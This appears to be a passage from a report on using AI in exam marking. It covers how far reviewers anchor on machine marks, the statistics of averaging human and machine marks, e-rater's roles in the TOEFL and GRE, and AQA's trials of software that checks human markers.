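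*PyEvalAI* (2025) reports how often tutors overruled an AI system in a real course. The system scored students' programming exercises in numerical mathematics, and tutors checked and corrected its output. They changed 95 of 277 scores, or 34 per cent. In 71 of those cases they also rewrote the feedback, and in another 22 they changed only the feedback. These tutors were clearly not approving everything. But their corrected scores were used to measure the AI's accuracy, so a wrong score that a tutor let through counted as correct. The study also did not measure how much tutors would have differed from one another.

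Most of the evidence on time comes from users' impressions. In *CoGrader* (2025), 12 university instructors and teaching assistants tried a tool that suggests grades for project reports and found it efficient. The markers in the essay experiment rated the efficiency of their AI help at 4.4 out of 5. A mathematics teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) was less impressed, because a poor suggestion meant doing the work again. None of these opinions measures how long a reviewer takes to reach a mark of the same quality.

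Two registered trials should help with the anchoring question. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned for autumn 2025, schoolteachers grade short pieces of work with no AI mark, with a suggested mark, or with a suggested mark and a one-sentence reason. The Greek experiment had no group that graded without an AI mark. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, teachers mark a real script with or without access to an AI chatbot. The researchers also vary the pupil's name, and will look at whether AI access changes average grades and the differences between teachers. Smaller differences may not mean better marking, because reviewers who all anchor on the same wrong mark will also agree with each other.

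### People correcting AI in other tasks

The next three experiments show separately what happens when an AI is right and when it is wrong, though none of them is about marking.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers without special training in fact-checking judge whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, a fact-checking AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the majority view of the human raters was right 80.6 per cent of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. These figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92 per cent of the time and the raters about 82 per cent.

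Using people's answers only for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. People were more accurate than the AI only where the AI's confidence was low, which favours sending them just those cases over having them review every one. On the other sentences, a typical rater who replaced the AI's verdict was more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. Trained examiners may well be more accurate than the AI on a larger share of responses, but an examining body would have to establish this.

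Jain and colleagues then tested ten kinds of assistance on the low-confidence sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they did better if the AI was right and no worse if it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the assistance that steered them most strongly towards an answer became harmful. A one-day trial with new reviewers may therefore be a poor guide to how well assistance works in the fourth week of a marking season.

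In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results across a wider range of tasks. They compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about knowledge, long documents, facts and deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, people were right 28.4 per cent of the time unaided. This rose to 38.3 per cent when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, barely above the model's own 37.7 per cent. Their accuracy improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but where it was wrong the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People had mostly gained by adopting the model's correct answers, which is useful but doesn't show that they can do a reviewer's job of rejecting wrong ones.

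Breaking a question into parts helped with some tasks but not with detecting deception. The benefit might extend to mark schemes with separate criteria, where a reviewer can check each judgement in turn, but probably less so to a single judgement of how good an argument is.

Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and rely on a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions and found that their performance did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of what they already knew, in effect counting the same evidence twice. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) concluded that, unless people could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give a case to a person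 alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI.

More suspicion of the machine is not a complete remedy for anchoring, because a suspicious reviewer may catch more bad marks but also replace more good ones. However, Williamson cites a review by Laux and colleagues (2024) that found ample support for keeping people involved.

### Ways to keep the review independent

The most direct protection is to make the reviewer record a mark before seeing the machine's. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) for evidence that making people decide first can reduce their over-reliance on AI advice, though this evidence, again, is not from marking. New Zealand's blind marking near the pass boundary goes further because the markers do not use the machine's mark at all.

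Marking first also makes anchoring measurable. If the examiner's first mark is 9, the machine's is 6 and her final mark is 8, she has moved a third of the way:

(8 − 9) / (6 − 9) = 1/3

A reviewer who marks a response before seeing the machine's mark may be right to move towards it afterwards, because it may reflect something she missed. The examining body can compare how far she moves when the machine is right with how far she moves when it is wrong. If the two distances are the same, she is not judging the suggestion on its merits. This method requires her to mark the whole response herself. Hiding the machine's mark on a random tenth of each reviewer's responses would take less work. If her marks typically differ from the machine's by one on those responses and almost never differ on the others, the suggestion is influencing her marks.

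Another possibility is for the software to highlight the sentences relevant to each criterion and leave the judgement to the reviewer, without showing her a mark. This approach succeeded in Jain and colleagues' experiment, but with facts that people could look up. The closest marking tool, described in University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, finds the passages relevant to each criterion but also judges whether the essay meets it and drafts feedback. In a randomised trial with 354 economics students, 11 teaching assistants could accept, reject or rewrite what the tool produced. The trial doesn't show whether highlights alone would keep marks accurate, because the tool supplied judgements along with the passages and the trial concerned feedback rather than marks. Highlights may also lead a reviewer to overlook a good argument in a paragraph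 the software left plain.

Examining bodies already test human markers with seed responses, which have an agreed mark. They could test reviewers by attaching a wrong machine mark to these responses. The Greek experiment planted one such error for each teacher and measured what the teacher did with it, but did not test whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert. The planted errors should be mistakes that the machine made during validation. Reviewers will spot a 0 on an excellent essay far more often than a 6 that should have been a 9, so a test that used only absurd marks would overstate how well they catch errors.

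A limit on workload is sensible because tired markers are less consistent, but each teacher in the Greek experiment had only one exercise, so its results can't show where to set the limit. An examining body could find out by planting errors and tracking how many reviewers catch as a session goes on. If they catch 70 per cent in the first hour and 40 per cent in the fourth, it should shorten the sessions.

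Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the machine, and software that makes changing a mark no harder than approving it. If one click approves a mark but a change requires a written explanation and brings a call from a supervisor, people will approve more marks. The examining body should record the machine's mark, the reviewer's mark and the time between them for every response. Williamson thinks that such data could be very useful for research and development. They would be less useful for retraining the machine if reviewers had anchored on its marks, because it would then learn from its own errors, recorded as human marks. The experiments above did not compare review with and without such a record, so they do not show how keeping one affects reviewers' accuracy.

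### What meaningful review would look like in numbers

The overrule rate, the share of machine marks that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. A rate near zero could come from an excellent machine or from reviewers who approve everything. Even a rate that matches the machine's error rate is weak evidence that reviewers are catching its errors, as the invented examination shows. The machine again gives 500 seriously wrong marks in 10,000. Reviewers fully correct every error they catch, but this time they can also change a sound mark to a seriously wrong one.

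| Errors caught | Sound marks spoiled | Overrule rate | Overrulings that improve the mark | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 500 |
| 60% | 0% | 3.0% | 100% | 200 |
| 60% | 2% | 4.9% | 61% | 390 |
| 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 21% | 780 |

The last two groups of reviewers overrule the machine almost equally often, at very close to its true error rate. One group leaves 390 wrong marks, but the other leaves 780, which is far more than there would be without any review. Correct marks outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly changing 1 per cent of the correct marks cancels the benefit of correcting 19 per cent of the wrong ones.

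An examining body therefore needs three figures. The first is the catch rate, which it can estimate by planting errors among the marks. If one reviewer sees 50 planted errors and catches 30, the estimate is 60 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. That estimate is precise enough to identify someone who approves everything, but not to rank good reviewers. Twenty reviewers with 50 planted errors each would reduce the margin for the group's overall rate to about three points.

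The second figure is the overrule rate, broken down by the direction of the change and by group of candidates. In the Greek experiment, teachers left more of the error uncorrected when a mark was too generous than when it was too harsh. If examiners do the same, marks will drift upwards even though a person has approved every one.

The third is the share of overrulings that improve the mark. Senior examiners can estimate it by re-marking a sample of responses whose marks were changed, without seeing either earlier mark. The sample should also include some responses whose marks were approved, so that the examiners cannot guess which marks a reviewer changed and can find errors that reviewers missed. In subjects with a range of legitimate marks, many changes will make a mark neither better nor worse, and the body should count those separately.

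The results of review should be compared with those of people marking everything themselves. In the third row of the table, reviewers catch most of the machine's errors and most of their changes are improvements, but they still leave 390 wrong marks. People marking the same examination without the machine would leave 400, so the case for using it would rest almost entirely on how much faster the reviewers worked.

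## What is gained when a person and a machine both mark and their marks are combined?

An examiner who reviews a machine's mark decides how far to trust it, and the experiments suggest that people often do this badly. The examining body can make that decision for her by fixing a rule in advance for combining her mark with the machine's. She and the machine then mark the response independently.

Suppose the examiner gives the League of Nations page 9 out of 12 and the machine gives it 6. Under equal averaging, the candidate gets 7.5. The body should keep the half marks until it adds up the paper, because always rounding them up would make the marking slightly more generous. In a weighted composite, one mark counts for more than the other. If the examiner's mark has two-thirds of the weight, the candidate gets 8.

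The body can also divide the mark scheme. If the question carried another 4 marks for spelling, punctuation and grammar, software could award those while the historian awarded the 12 for history. The body would then add the two marks instead of averaging them, so nothing would offset a machine error in the 4 marks. The machine is the sole marker for that part of the scheme, so using it there requires the same evidence as for any sole marker.

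Averaging a person's mark with a machine's saves a lot of reading in a testing programme that pays two people to read every essay, because the machine can replace one of them. It saves no reading in England, where one person normally marks each response.

### How much averaging helps

A marker's error is the distance between the mark given and the mark a panel of senior examiners would agree on. Suppose the examiner's errors have a spread (a standard deviation) of 1.5 marks and the machine's a spread of 1.2. If the examiner's mark has weight *w*, the spread of the combined mark's errors is:

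√(*w*² × 1.5² + (1 − *w*)² × 1.2² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × *ρ* × 1.5 × 1.2)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the machine's errors and the examiner's. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and approaches 1 as the two markers make more similar errors, in the same direction, on the same responses. With equal weights and independent errors, the combined error is √(0.5625 + 0.36), or about 0.96, which is clearly lower than either marker's error alone. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the last term adds 0.54 under the square root and the combined error rises to about 1.21, so the average is no better than the machine alone.

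| Correlation of errors | Error spread, equal weights | Best weight for the examiner | Error spread, best weights | Marks more than 3 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.1% |

The last column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that neither marker is more generous overall. As the correlation rises, the two markers agree more closely and the second mark becomes less useful. At 0.8 they almost never differ by more than three marks, which could be reported as a good result, but averaging them does more harm than good. Errors the machine learns from human marks raise the correlation. Anchoring does too, so the examiner has to mark without seeing the machine's mark.

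The body can't estimate this correlation from agreement figures alone. It needs a few hundred responses with marks agreed by a panel, so that it can compare the two markers' errors.

The formula covers only errors that vary from one response to the next. If both markers give one mark too many to every long, fluent answer, their average is also one mark too high, whatever the weights.

### When the two marks are far apart

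Averaging makes little sense when one of the marks is plainly wrong. If the examiner gives 9 and the machine gives 3 because it has misread an unusual argument, the average of 6 still includes half of the machine's error. The body can deal with such cases by setting a discrepancy threshold. It might average marks that are up to three apart and send any answer with a wider gap to a senior examiner, who should also mark it without seeing either mark.

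It then needs a rule for using the third mark. Magoosh's *Let's Tackle the TOEFL*, a test-preparation company's guide, describes an older rule for the speaking test, when two people scored each response from 0 to 4. If their scores differed by more than one point, a third person also scored the response, and the result was the average of all three. That rule would turn the history page's marks of 9, 3 and 9 into a 7, so the candidate would still lose two marks because of a mistake that adjudication had just exposed. Letting the senior examiner's mark replace both would give her the 9, but her result would rest on one person's judgement. Averaging the two closest marks also gives 9 here and keeps a second opinion, though the result can be wrong if the third marker makes the same mistake as one of the others.

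A lower threshold for adjudication catches more errors but requires more readings. If the markers' errors are independent, a threshold of three marks would send about 1,200 of the 10,000 responses in this example to adjudication, and a threshold of two would send about 3,000. Few adjudications can mean that both markers are accurate, but can also mean that they make the same errors.

### E-rater and the TOEFL essay

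The best-known combination of this kind was in TOEFL's writing section. Enright and Quinlan's *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners with E-Rater[R]* describes a proposal for e-rater to provide one of two ratings for the Independent task, in which candidates argued for an opinion, and for a person to provide the other. Enright and Quinlan built their argument for validity around the combined process.

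In *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the TOEFL Independent and Integrated*, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) extended the work to the Integrated task, in which candidates wrote about a passage and a lecture. They built some models for single questions and some generic models, which use the same feature weights for many questions. With a generic model, ETS does not have to collect a new set of marked essays for each question.

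E-rater's strengths and weaknesses suited this role. It measures features such as grammar and usage errors, vocabulary complexity and organisation. ETS considers it appropriate for essays marked on the quality of the writing rather than on whether their claims are correct. A person reading the same essay could notice that a well-organised paragraph was nonsense. ETS reports that on the Independent task, e-rater agreed with a person more closely than two people agreed with each other. That made it an attractive replacement for one of the two people, although shared errors would also produce close agreement.

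ETS used to present the human reader as part of the case for the test. It wrote in its account of e-rater that combining human and automated scores brought reliability and measurement benefits while keeping a human reader "in the loop".

### TOEFL since January 2026

ETS introduced a redesigned TOEFL on 21 January 2026. Candidates now write an email and a contribution to an academic discussion, each scored from 0 to 5. They also put sentences together in a task with right and wrong answers. *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026) states that ETS's AI scoring engine will score the spoken and written responses. ETS uses human ratings to train and oversee the engine.

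According to the *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, 2025), people step in when the engine's confidence is low or it has difficulty with a response, and they regularly review a random sample. This is routing with a sample check rather than a combined mark. The manual isn't entirely consistent, because it also describes a platform that sends responses to multiple independent raters. That passage may describe the responses that do go to people, or the older process. TOEFL Resources, an independent site, reported from an ETS event that ETS seemed unlikely to send every response to a human rater. Together, these sources suggest that the machine alone now marks most candidates' writing.

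The manual supports the change with a study of 1,914 written responses, each scored by two people. The machine's scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of the two human scores, and the human scores correlated at 0.85 with each other. An average of two scores is more reliable than either score alone and so easier to match, which means the machine's slightly higher figure doesn't put it ahead. A third person whose scores correlated at 0.85 with each of the others' would correlate at about 0.88 with their average. On speaking, the machine reached 0.89, against 0.96 between two people, and a comparable third person would have reached about 0.97. On these figures, the machine is a good marker but still a little behind a person on writing and further behind on speaking.

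Losing the routine human reading matters most for qualities the engine measures indirectly. In an email, it measures content partly by the number of sentences and how closely the text resembles the question, and politeness partly by hedging words and modal verbs such as "could". An email can have plenty of these features and still annoy its recipient. A person used to provide half of the evidence on such an email, but now might never see it.

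Candidates can still pay for scoring specialists to review their writing or speaking within 30 days, according to ETS's *TOEFL iBT® Information Bulletin* (2026). The score can go down as well as up, and candidates who have already asked ETS to send their scores to an institution cannot request a review.

### Why a third marker can make things worse

Once a machine marks every response, adding another machine costs very little. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) tested what adding more machines achieves. Thirty university students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails, on tasks from the Advanced Placement (AP) Chinese examination, which American school students take for college credit. Two trained people and seven language models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all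 120 pieces from 0 to 6.

Generalizability theory divides the variation in marks according to where it comes from. On the emails, the human marks varied as follows:

- 0.504 from lasting differences between students
- 0.297 from students doing better on one email than on the other
- 0.054 from raters favouring particular students
- 0.088 from everything else that affects how students rank.

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in marks that comes from lasting differences between students. For one person marking one email, it was 0.504 ÷ (0.504 + 0.297 + 0.054 + 0.088), or about 0.53, compared with 0.29 for one language model. It was 0.81 when two people marked all four pieces and 0.71 when two models did.

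Song and colleagues then estimated the reliability of mixed teams. One person with two models was more reliable than three models on both stories and emails. But on the emails, one person with two models was less reliable than one person with one model.

This happens because Song and colleagues gave every rater an equal share of the combined mark, which is common practice. With one person and one model, the person's mark counts for half. Adding a second model reduces the person's share to a third, so the combined mark depends more on the models, which are less reliable than the person.

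Adding more models would not have solved the problem. In the models' marks, the variation from students ranking differently on the two emails was 0.433, compared with 0.345 from lasting differences between students. Some of that variation in ranking may be real, since people also found that students did better on one email than the other, but it was relatively much larger in the models' marks. The models shared this variation, so averaging their marks doesn't reduce it. On the study's figures, even an unlimited number of such models marking one email would reach a coefficient of only about 0.44, below that of a single person.

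An examining body could keep the person's weight at one half and give each of the two models a quarter. Under the study's assumptions, adding the second model could then only help. However, adding another task may help more than adding another marker. Song and colleagues estimated that, with one person marking, each student would need to write at least four stories and four emails to reach a coefficient of 0.80. With two people marking, two of each would be enough.

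Thirty students are too few to estimate any of these values precisely, and newer models have replaced all seven, so the coefficients are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. The weights could have the same effect in any team whose added markers are less reliable and tend to make the same errors.

### The 2012 acceptance criteria

Before combining marks, a testing organisation has to decide whether the machine's are good enough to count. Many still start from the framework by Williamson and colleagues. The limits that practitioners usually quote from it are these:

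| What to compare | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| The machine's marks with a person's | QWK and correlation of at least 0.70 |
| That agreement with the agreement between two people | A loss of no more than 0.10 |
| The average machine mark with the average human mark | A standardised difference of no more than 0.15 |
| The same averages within each group of candidates | A standardised difference of no more than 0.10 |

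A system can meet a minimum QWK of 0.70 with a person but still fail a test that limits how far it falls below the agreement between two people. For example, a system with a QWK of 0.74 passes the first test but fails the second if two people reach 0.85 with each other, because the gap is 0.11.

The limit for groups is tighter because a difference that looks small overall can be unfair to the candidates it affects. WestEd, an American research organisation, also gives 0.10 as an example limit and wants the comparison made separately for every student group.

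Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests, which explains why such modest limits can be reasonable. If marks have a standard deviation of three, a standardised difference of 0.10 is 0.3 of a mark, and averaging the machine's mark equally with an unbiased examiner's reduces it to 0.15. A discrepancy threshold also catches the largest differences between the two marks. A body that applies the same limits to a machine that marks alone loses the protections that justified them.

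The criteria are incomplete even for the role they were written for, because they test the machine's mark and not the combined one. A machine that reproduced every human mark, including the errors, would meet all four criteria without improving the combined mark. The body should also check whether the combined marks are closer to a panel's marks than the examiner's marks alone are, or whether they better predict how the same candidates do on other writing tasks.

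### Weights, double credit and drift

The body needs a justification for the weights that it can publish. In the invented example, tuning the weights hardly matters when errors are independent, because the best weights only reduce the error spread from 0.96 to 0.94. When the errors correlate at 0.6, the formula would give the examiner a weight of only 0.24. The machine's mark would then determine most of the result because the machine does well on ordinary responses, leaving little protection for a candidate with an unusual response. A body might reasonably accept a slightly larger typical error to keep the examiner's weight at a half.

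Giving the two sets of marks equal weight may also not give them equal influence. If the examiners' marks have a spread of three and the machine's cluster in the middle with a spread of 1.5, the examiners have about twice as much influence on how candidates rank. Rescaling the machine's marks to the same spread would correct this but would also enlarge its errors, so the body would have to recalculate the benefit of combining the marks.

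Double credit, when the examiner and the machine both give credit for the same quality, is harder to see. Barkaoui and Woodworth point out that machines may use different criteria from people or weigh the same criteria differently. Suppose a mark scheme gives argument 70 per cent of the weight and language 30 per cent, and the examiner follows it, but the machine's mark depends 20 per cent on argument and 80 per cent on language. If both sets of marks have the same spread, averaging them gives argument 45 per cent of the weight and language 55 per cent. Good writers then get more credit for their language than the mark scheme specifies.

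Dividing the scheme may not prevent this, because a historian may find a clearly written argument more convincing while the software rewards the same clarity under grammar. The body could test for it by correcting the spelling and grammar in a few hundred responses and giving the originals and the corrected versions to different historians. If the corrected versions get higher marks for history, the historians are already rewarding language.

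Either marker can also drift. If the examiners gradually become half a mark harsher during the session, the combined marks fall by a quarter of a mark. But the share of pairs more than three marks apart rises only from about 12 to 13 per cent, so the adjudicators are unlikely to notice. The average gap between the two sets of marks shows the drift much more clearly. Over 400 responses it would normally vary by only about 0.1 of a mark, so a shift of half a mark would stand out.

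The gap between the examiners' marks and the machine's cannot show whose marking has changed. Seed responses can show whether the examiners have become harsher, and re-running the machine on a fixed set of responses can show whether its marks have changed. The body needs both checks, especially if it retrains the machine on recent human marks. If the machine learned from the harsher examiners, the gap would close and no longer trigger the alarm, but the combined marks would fall by the full half mark.

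## How can a machine check the work of human markers?

Averaging a person's mark with a machine's lets some of the machine's errors into the result. An examining body can keep them out by using the machine's mark only to look for mistakes in the person's.

In England, examiners marked more than 17 million GCSE, AS and A-level scripts in summer 2025, on around 73,000 contracts, according to Ofqual. Few responses get a second human reading, but software could give every response a second mark once handwritten answers are digitised.

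The body can compare the two marks for a single response and send the response to another person if the marks are far apart. It can also collect all the differences for one marker and look for a pattern, such as marks that are regularly too high.

### A large gap on one response

Suppose the examiner gives the League of Nations page 4 out of 12 and the machine gives it 9. The gap exceeds the three-mark threshold, so the page goes to a senior examiner, who finds that the first examiner overlooked a paragraph on a spare sheet and also gives it 9. A machine is good at catching this kind of mistake. Missing a paragraph or typing 4 instead of 9 has little to do with how the candidate writes, so the machine is unlikely to go wrong on the same response for the same reason.

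Smaller errors get through. If the examiner had given 7, the gap would have been two marks and nobody would have looked again.

The first examiner never sees the machine's mark, so it cannot influence hers, which Williamson lists as an advantage of marking in parallel. The senior examiner has less protection, because Williamson says reviewers must be confident in weighing the merits and likely risks of both marks, which suggests that they would see both. Even if she marks the page blind first, she may expect to find an error because it was sent to her, so the exam body should mix some unflagged responses into her work.

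In the hypothetical examination with 10,000 responses, 480 of the 860 flagged responses had a correct human mark. If adjudicators chose the machine's mark for one in ten of those, they would replace 48 correct marks with wrong ones.

### A pattern across one marker's work

A marker who is half a mark too generous on every response will hardly ever exceed a threshold of three marks, but her average will give her away. Suppose she has marked 200 responses, and the differences between her marks and the machine's have a spread of 1.5 marks. The standard error, which measures how much her average difference would vary by chance, is:

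1.5 / √200 ≈ 0.11

If a marker's scores average half a mark higher than the machine's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.7, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

If a marker's marks average about 0.5 higher than the machine's, the machine may be marking too harshly, so the exam body has to compare her with other markers. If their marks average 0.3 higher than the machine's, she is only about 0.2 of a mark more generous than they are, and that difference could be due to chance.

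The body then has to choose how far a marker's average can be from everyone else's before it investigates. Suppose the limit is 0.3 of a mark. Among 1,000 markers who were neither lenient nor severe, about five would exceed the limit by chance. A marker who was half a mark too generous would have about a 97 per cent chance of exceeding it. If the body repeats the test every day, the number of false alarms will grow.

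Other marking problems need different calculations. To look for drift, the body can compare a marker's first hundred responses with her second hundred, but the standard error of that comparison is about 0.21, so a half-mark drift is harder to detect than a half-mark error in her overall average. A careless marker may mark too high as often as too low and have an ordinary average, but her differences from the machine will vary more than other markers' do. A marker who overuses the middle of the scale will be generous to weak responses and harsh to strong ones. Since machines often bunch their marks too, she may agree with the machine more closely than a colleague who uses the whole scale properly.

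All these calculations assume that the machine treats all markers' responses alike. Suppose it is one mark too harsh on weak spellers, who wrote half of this marker's responses but only a tenth of everyone else's. She will appear 0.4 of a mark too generous even if her marking is perfect. Checking more of her responses reduces the standard error but not the bias, so the body becomes more confident of a false conclusion.

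The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 finding that e-rater seemed less severe on language than human raters. Such a system could make a marker look harsh if her candidates wrote weak English. Allocating responses at random reduces these imbalances. Where whole schools' scripts go to one marker, the body should compare her with others who marked similar responses.

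### Seed responses and second markers

Examining bodies already use seed responses and second marking to look for unreliable markers. The table shows how precisely each method could measure one marker's leniency over 200 responses. For simplicity, it assumes a spread of 1.5 marks in every comparison, although differences from a carefully agreed mark would probably vary less.

| Method | Compared with | Responses compared | Standard error | Main weakness |
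|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, 5 per cent | Senior examiners' agreed marks | 10 | 0.47 | Too few responses to show a small shift |
| Second marking, 10 per cent | Another marker's marks | 20 | 0.34 | The other marker may be at fault |
| Machine, every response | The machine's marks | 200 | 0.11 | The machine may misjudge this marker's candidates |

The machine's advantage is how much of the marking it can cover. It also applies the same comparison to every marker, whereas two markers who second-mark each other's work may both be lenient. But of these checks, only seed responses have a mark that senior examiners have agreed in advance, so only seed responses can reveal leniency that all the markers share and the machine has learned from them.

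The machine is therefore more useful for deciding which marking to check than for deciding whose mark is right. When a marker's average moves, the body could give her more seed responses that day, similar to the answers on which she and the machine differ.

### The check score in the GRE

ETS used this arrangement in the GRE's Analytical Writing section, where one person and e-rater scored each essay. If the two scores were close, the person's score became the final score. If not, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, bringing in a third person if those scores differed by more than a point. E-rater's score was never included in the final score, so ETS called it a check score.

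Under an earlier arrangement that ETS described, two trained people scored every essay, so the machine check saved many second readings. In England, where one person usually marks alone, it would add some second readings. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, said that roughly 98 per cent of writing scores came out the same as with two or more people. If that is right, ETS could drop most second readings without changing many results. The figure doesn't show how many human errors the check caught, or how much it would improve on a single marker.

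Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, also tested a biased checker for ETS, introducing a bias to imitate training e-rater on a less able group of candidates. The need for adjudication rose by between 5 and 8 per cent, yet the final writing scores agreed better with all-human scoring than before. This happened because a worse checker's scores differ from human scores more often, so ETS has to pay for a second human reading of more essays.

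That protection depends on the machine's mark never counting towards the final score. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) compared six ways of calculating scores, using six samples of essays, and argued for combining human and machine scores instead of using the machine's score only as a check.

ETS seems to have followed their advice. According to PrepScholar, another test-preparation company, the candidate now gets the average of the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree, and the average of two human scores when they do not. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* confirms that essays still receive an e-rater score but does not explain how it affects the result. So although the GRE is good evidence that a check score can work, it probably no longer uses one.

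Averaging the human and machine scores uses information that a check would discard, since a check uses the machine's score only to decide whether a second reading is needed. But averaging also adds half of any consistent machine error to the final mark when the error is too small to trigger a second reading.

An exam body can use an automated scoring system such as e-rater as an additional rater or as a check on human ratings. To choose between these uses, it needs a measure of candidates' writing that depends on neither. An ETS researcher used the scores of people who had taken the writing section twice. He took their final score from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings, and tested how well scores from the other sitting predicted it under each use of e-rater.

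### AQA's trials

In 2023, Colin Hughes, then chief executive of AQA, England's biggest exam board, said that AQA could use AI to check markers' work "pretty much tomorrow morning". He said public confidence was the only obstacle, according to Schools Week's *Only public confidence stopping us from using AI in marking says AQA*.

AQA's research suggests that more work was needed before a machine could check markers' work during a live exam series. Slides in GradeMaker's *AI in Assessment Webinar* (2024) show how AQA's researchers trained a version of BERT on marked responses to predict the marks for others. They ran dozens of experiments for each question, varying the training data, the part of the system that assigns marks and the amount of extra training. That much experimentation is feasible for old exam questions, but not for hundreds of new ones in a few weeks of marking.

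Tes (2024) reported that the machine's marks matched those of senior examiners for 80 per cent of shorter responses, which included answers to GCSE biology questions worth three and four marks. For responses worth six marks, they matched 65 per cent of the time. Tes did not report how often two senior examiners would have agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from errors in the machine's marking.

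Those rates are rather low for checking single responses. If AQA re-marked every mismatch on a question with 50,000 answers, senior examiners would have to read 10,000 responses at the higher rate and 17,500 at the lower one. AQA could flag only gaps of two marks or more, but on a three-mark question it would ignore one-mark errors, which are worth a third of the total.

The same machine could be much better at identifying a marker whose marking is unusual. Suppose ordinary markers agree with it on 80 per cent of responses. Over 200 responses, chance would rarely move a marker's agreement rate by more than six percentage points, so a marker who agreed on only 65 per cent would stand out clearly. AQA's stated aim was to find and correct "any aberrancy in the marking of particular individuals", and its results look more promising for this purpose.

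In summer 2024 AQA planned to repeat the work on that year's GCSE and A-level data, in subjects with tens of thousands of entries. It hoped eventually to find marking problems while there was still time to fix them, but it would not use the trial's results to change anyone's marks. AQA does not appear to have published the outcome, so there is no public count of the errors this kind of check would find in English examinations or the grades it would change.

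Tes asked whether it was ethical to leave marks unchanged if the trial found problems. AQA replied that it did not yet know whether the method was robust. That is a good reason not to change a mark based only on the machine's result, but a weaker reason not to ask a person to check the mark, since a second reading is useful even if the machine turns out to be wrong.

A live version would also have to learn from the first few days' marks on the new questions, and those would come mostly from the markers AQA wanted to check. The version that checks a particular marker would at least have to be trained without the responses she marked. Otherwise it could learn her habits and reproduce them in its own marks.

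### Why this role appeals to regulators

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as promising for the quality assurance of marking but far from ready to take over high-stakes marking. Jo Handford and Joanna Williamson, who wrote the paper, think that using AI for quality assurance could make marking more consistent while keeping human expertise at the centre. An examiner would still read each candidate's work, and a person could explain the mark if the candidate challenged it. Williamson supports this use of AI as one of several checks, not as a replacement for the others.

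A flag needs less explanation than a mark if it only leads a person to read the response again. Using a machine to check markers therefore also avoids much of an objection from inside AQA. In *AI and exam marking*, Aloisi (2023), who was AQA's head of research and development, recalls arguing that AI systems could not be good markers, or good reviewers of marking, even when accurate, because they could not explain their decisions as a person can.

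Still, the machine may help least where human marking most needs checking. Tom Richmond, founder of the education think tank EDSK, told Tes that long essays in subjects such as English and history are the greatest barrier to reliable marking. Those essays are also hard for software to mark, and AQA's own match rate fell as answers got longer. A large gap between the machine's mark and the examiner's may well point to a mistake on a biology answer, but on a 40-mark history essay it may only mean that the examiner recognised an unusual argument.

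Even a low rate of flags creates a lot of work for senior examiners. If the machine sent them one response from each of 1 per cent of England's scripts, they would have 170,000 extra responses to read. At three minutes each, this would take 8,500 hours in the weeks when they are busiest. Those hours could instead go into better standardisation or more seed responses, so a fair trial has to compare the machine with other uses of the same time.

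### How markers may learn from the machine

Although the machine's marks never count, they can affect results by changing how people mark. Suppose a candidate writes an original answer that deserves 10, and an examiner guesses that the machine will give it only 6. If a gap of more than three marks leads to a call from her supervisor, she can avoid the call by giving 9. She doesn't need to see the machine's marks, because she will learn from experience which answers lead to calls.

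Using a machine to monitor a marker's overall work could do more damage than using it to check individual marks. Suppose the machine marks candidates who write in a second language one mark too low, and an examiner who marks fairly has many of their scripts. The figures make her look lenient. Her supervisor tells her to be stricter, she lowers her marks, and her agreement with the machine improves. The exam body would record this as successful retraining, even though her marks now carry the machine's bias into the results.

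Supervisors should therefore show markers the responses that a senior examiner would have marked differently, and never just tell them to move closer to the machine's marks. The body can track how often markers agree with the machine and how well they do on seed responses. If agreement rises during the session but performance on the seeds does not, the markers are probably learning to imitate the machine. The seeds should include some original answers that the machine is known to mark badly.

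### Acting on the evidence

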